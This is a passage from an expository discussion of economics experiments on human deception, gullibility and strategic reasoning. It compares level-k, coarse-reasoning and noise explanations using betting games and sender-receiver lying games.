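2. When player 1 knows that the state is A or B, he therefore refuses too, since a bet could go ahead only in B, where he would get 5.
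3. When player 2 knows that the state is B or C, she can work out that player 1 would refuse in B. A bet could go ahead only in C, where she would get 5, so she refuses as well.

Crawford reports that about half of the subjects bet anyway, as in several earlier experiments. If everyone had been a level-1 player, more would have bet, since every player 1 and two-thirds of player 2s would have been willing to.

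Brocas and colleagues used five sets of payoffs. In some of them equilibrium calls for betting, so players could err either by betting or by not betting. Subjects made the equilibrium choice about half the time in decisions that need two steps of reasoning, like the second one above, and about a quarter of the time in decisions that need three.

The experimenters hid each payoff in an on-screen box that opened only while the player held down the mouse button over it. This let them see who had collected enough information to find the equilibrium. In the third step, for example, player 2 has to check what she would get in state A, although she already knows that the state is not A. She needs this number to predict player 1, who doesn't know what she knows. Subjects who opened all the necessary boxes were two to five times as likely to make the equilibrium choice.

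Brocas and colleagues sorted the subjects into four groups by what they looked at and what they chose. One group, 12 per cent of subjects, usually opened the boxes they needed and played the equilibrium, much as level-3 players would. Another 21 per cent often had the information they needed but drew the wrong conclusion in the harder decisions. The other two groups, together 67 per cent of subjects, often failed to open boxes they needed. The smaller of these coped with the easier decisions and roughly resembled level-2 players. The larger resembled level-1 players, spent the least time on their choices and rarely found the equilibrium.

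The level-1 group earned the least, but the 12 per cent who reasoned best did not earn the most. They refused some bets that would have paid off against the opponents they faced, because they assumed those opponents were as careful as they were. Unlike Crawford's sophisticated players, they did not know how common each kind of player was.

These games test gullibility, not deception, but a player who doesn't ask why someone is willing to bet with him is easy to swindle.

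### Telling the explanations apart

Aversion to lying could explain why Wang's Senders were so truthful. It can't by itself explain why Receivers trusted them too much, because in an equilibrium where Senders are averse to lying, Receivers know how far to discount what they hear. The aversion also seems to depend on the setting. In another version of Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, described in the 2016 draft, human Senders could lie as often as they liked. They lied 46 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them lied at least once. The draft suggests that the players' opposed interests may account for this. People may have fewer scruples about lying to an opponent than to somebody whose interests they partly share.

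Noise is another possible explanation. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more points. The deceptive tactic should therefore become more common when it earns more. When the fifth period counted ten times, deceivers earned 272 points more than earlier liars, compared with 69 in the main version, but fewer Senders used the tactic. This counts against the noise explanation, although Ettinger and Jehiel didn't calculate the quantal response equilibrium of their game.

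A simpler experiment provides clearer evidence that people's errors have a pattern. Crawford (2014), in the lectures *Behavioural Economics*, describes a game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995. Each of 15 to 18 people picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average wins a prize. If the fraction is one half, nobody should pick more than 50. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 25, and so on down to the equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0. None of Nagel's subjects chose 0 in the first round. Their guesses clustered near the numbers reached by multiplying 50 by the fraction one, two or three times, such as 25 and 12.5 when the fraction is one half. Random errors around the equilibrium would not produce such clusters. Crawford estimates that level-k models predict at least half of the departures from equilibrium in most experiments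 of this kind, where players choose once and send no messages.

Level-k reasoning is harder to separate from coarse reasoning. Suppose the level-k anchors in Ettinger and Jehiel's game are a Sender who tosses a coin and a Receiver who believes everything. A level-1 Receiver then behaves exactly like their coarse Receiver, and a level-1 Sender uses the deceptive tactic. The two theories differ at higher levels. A level-2 Receiver would fully believe the first four messages and then act as though the fifth had an 80 per cent chance of being a lie, but few Receivers did this. A level-3 Sender would tell the truth in all five periods, and almost no Senders did.

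Level-k also has trouble explaining the Senders who seemed to toss coins. In the coarse model, they make up three-quarters of Senders and do so because they don't see how their messages affect later trust. In the level-k model, they would have to be anchor players, whom Crawford usually treats as existing only in other players' minds. The coarse model therefore fits the twenty-period game somewhat better, but level-k does better in Wang's game, where players receive no averages that could mislead them.

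Tracking what players look at doesn't settle the matter either. Brocas and colleagues can distinguish people who never saw the relevant payoffs from people who saw them and drew the wrong conclusion. But they don't use this evidence to test Jehiel's model, cursed equilibrium or quantal response, because none of those theories specifies what players should look at. A better test would be a deception game with fixed payoffs, in which some Receivers see the Senders' past lies period by period and others see only an overall average. Jehiel's model predicts that the first group would be harder to fool, whereas a level-k player who reasons only from the payoffs would ignore the past lies in either case. Huck, Jehiel and Rutter have already made this kind of comparison in games without deception.

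### What experience teaches

In the main version of Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, the share of trusting Receivers was the same in the fifth round as in the first two. But this average conceals a difference between Receivers who had met a deceiver in an earlier round and those who had not. These are the figures for the last two rounds:

| | Trusting in period five | Cautious in period five |
|---|---|---|
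| **Main version** | | |
| Had never met a deceiver | 74% | 3% |
| Had met a deceiver | 48% | 30% |
| **Senders' payoffs known** | | |
| Had never met a deceiver | 42% | 17% |
| Had met a deceiver | 13% | 60% |

The computer paired players at random, so the experience itself probably caused these differences, not the kind of person who had it, though the groups were small. Receivers who knew what the Sender wanted seem to have learned more from being fooled. In the version where they knew this, deceivers no longer earned significantly more than other Senders by the third round. This fits the learning objection, since one or two losses taught many Receivers. It also fits Ettinger and Jehiel's reply that deceivers can rely on a supply of newcomers.

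People learned more slowly in the betting games. *Measuring Attention and Strategic Behavior in Games with Private Information*, an earlier version of the study by Brocas and colleagues, reports only modest movement towards equilibrium over 40 trials. This may be because a player who loses a bet learns which state occurred but can blame bad luck and never ask why his opponent was willing to bet. A Receiver who catches a Sender lying in the most important period can be surer that he was deceived.

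The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* concludes that players with enough experience of similar games tend strongly towards equilibrium. But that experience has to include finding out about the lies. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the computer exposed every lie at the end of the period. In a financial market experiment by Marie Claire Villeval and a co-author, Senders could choose between lies that the other side could detect and lies that the Senders could plausibly deny. When Senders had a reputation to protect, they switched to deniable lies.
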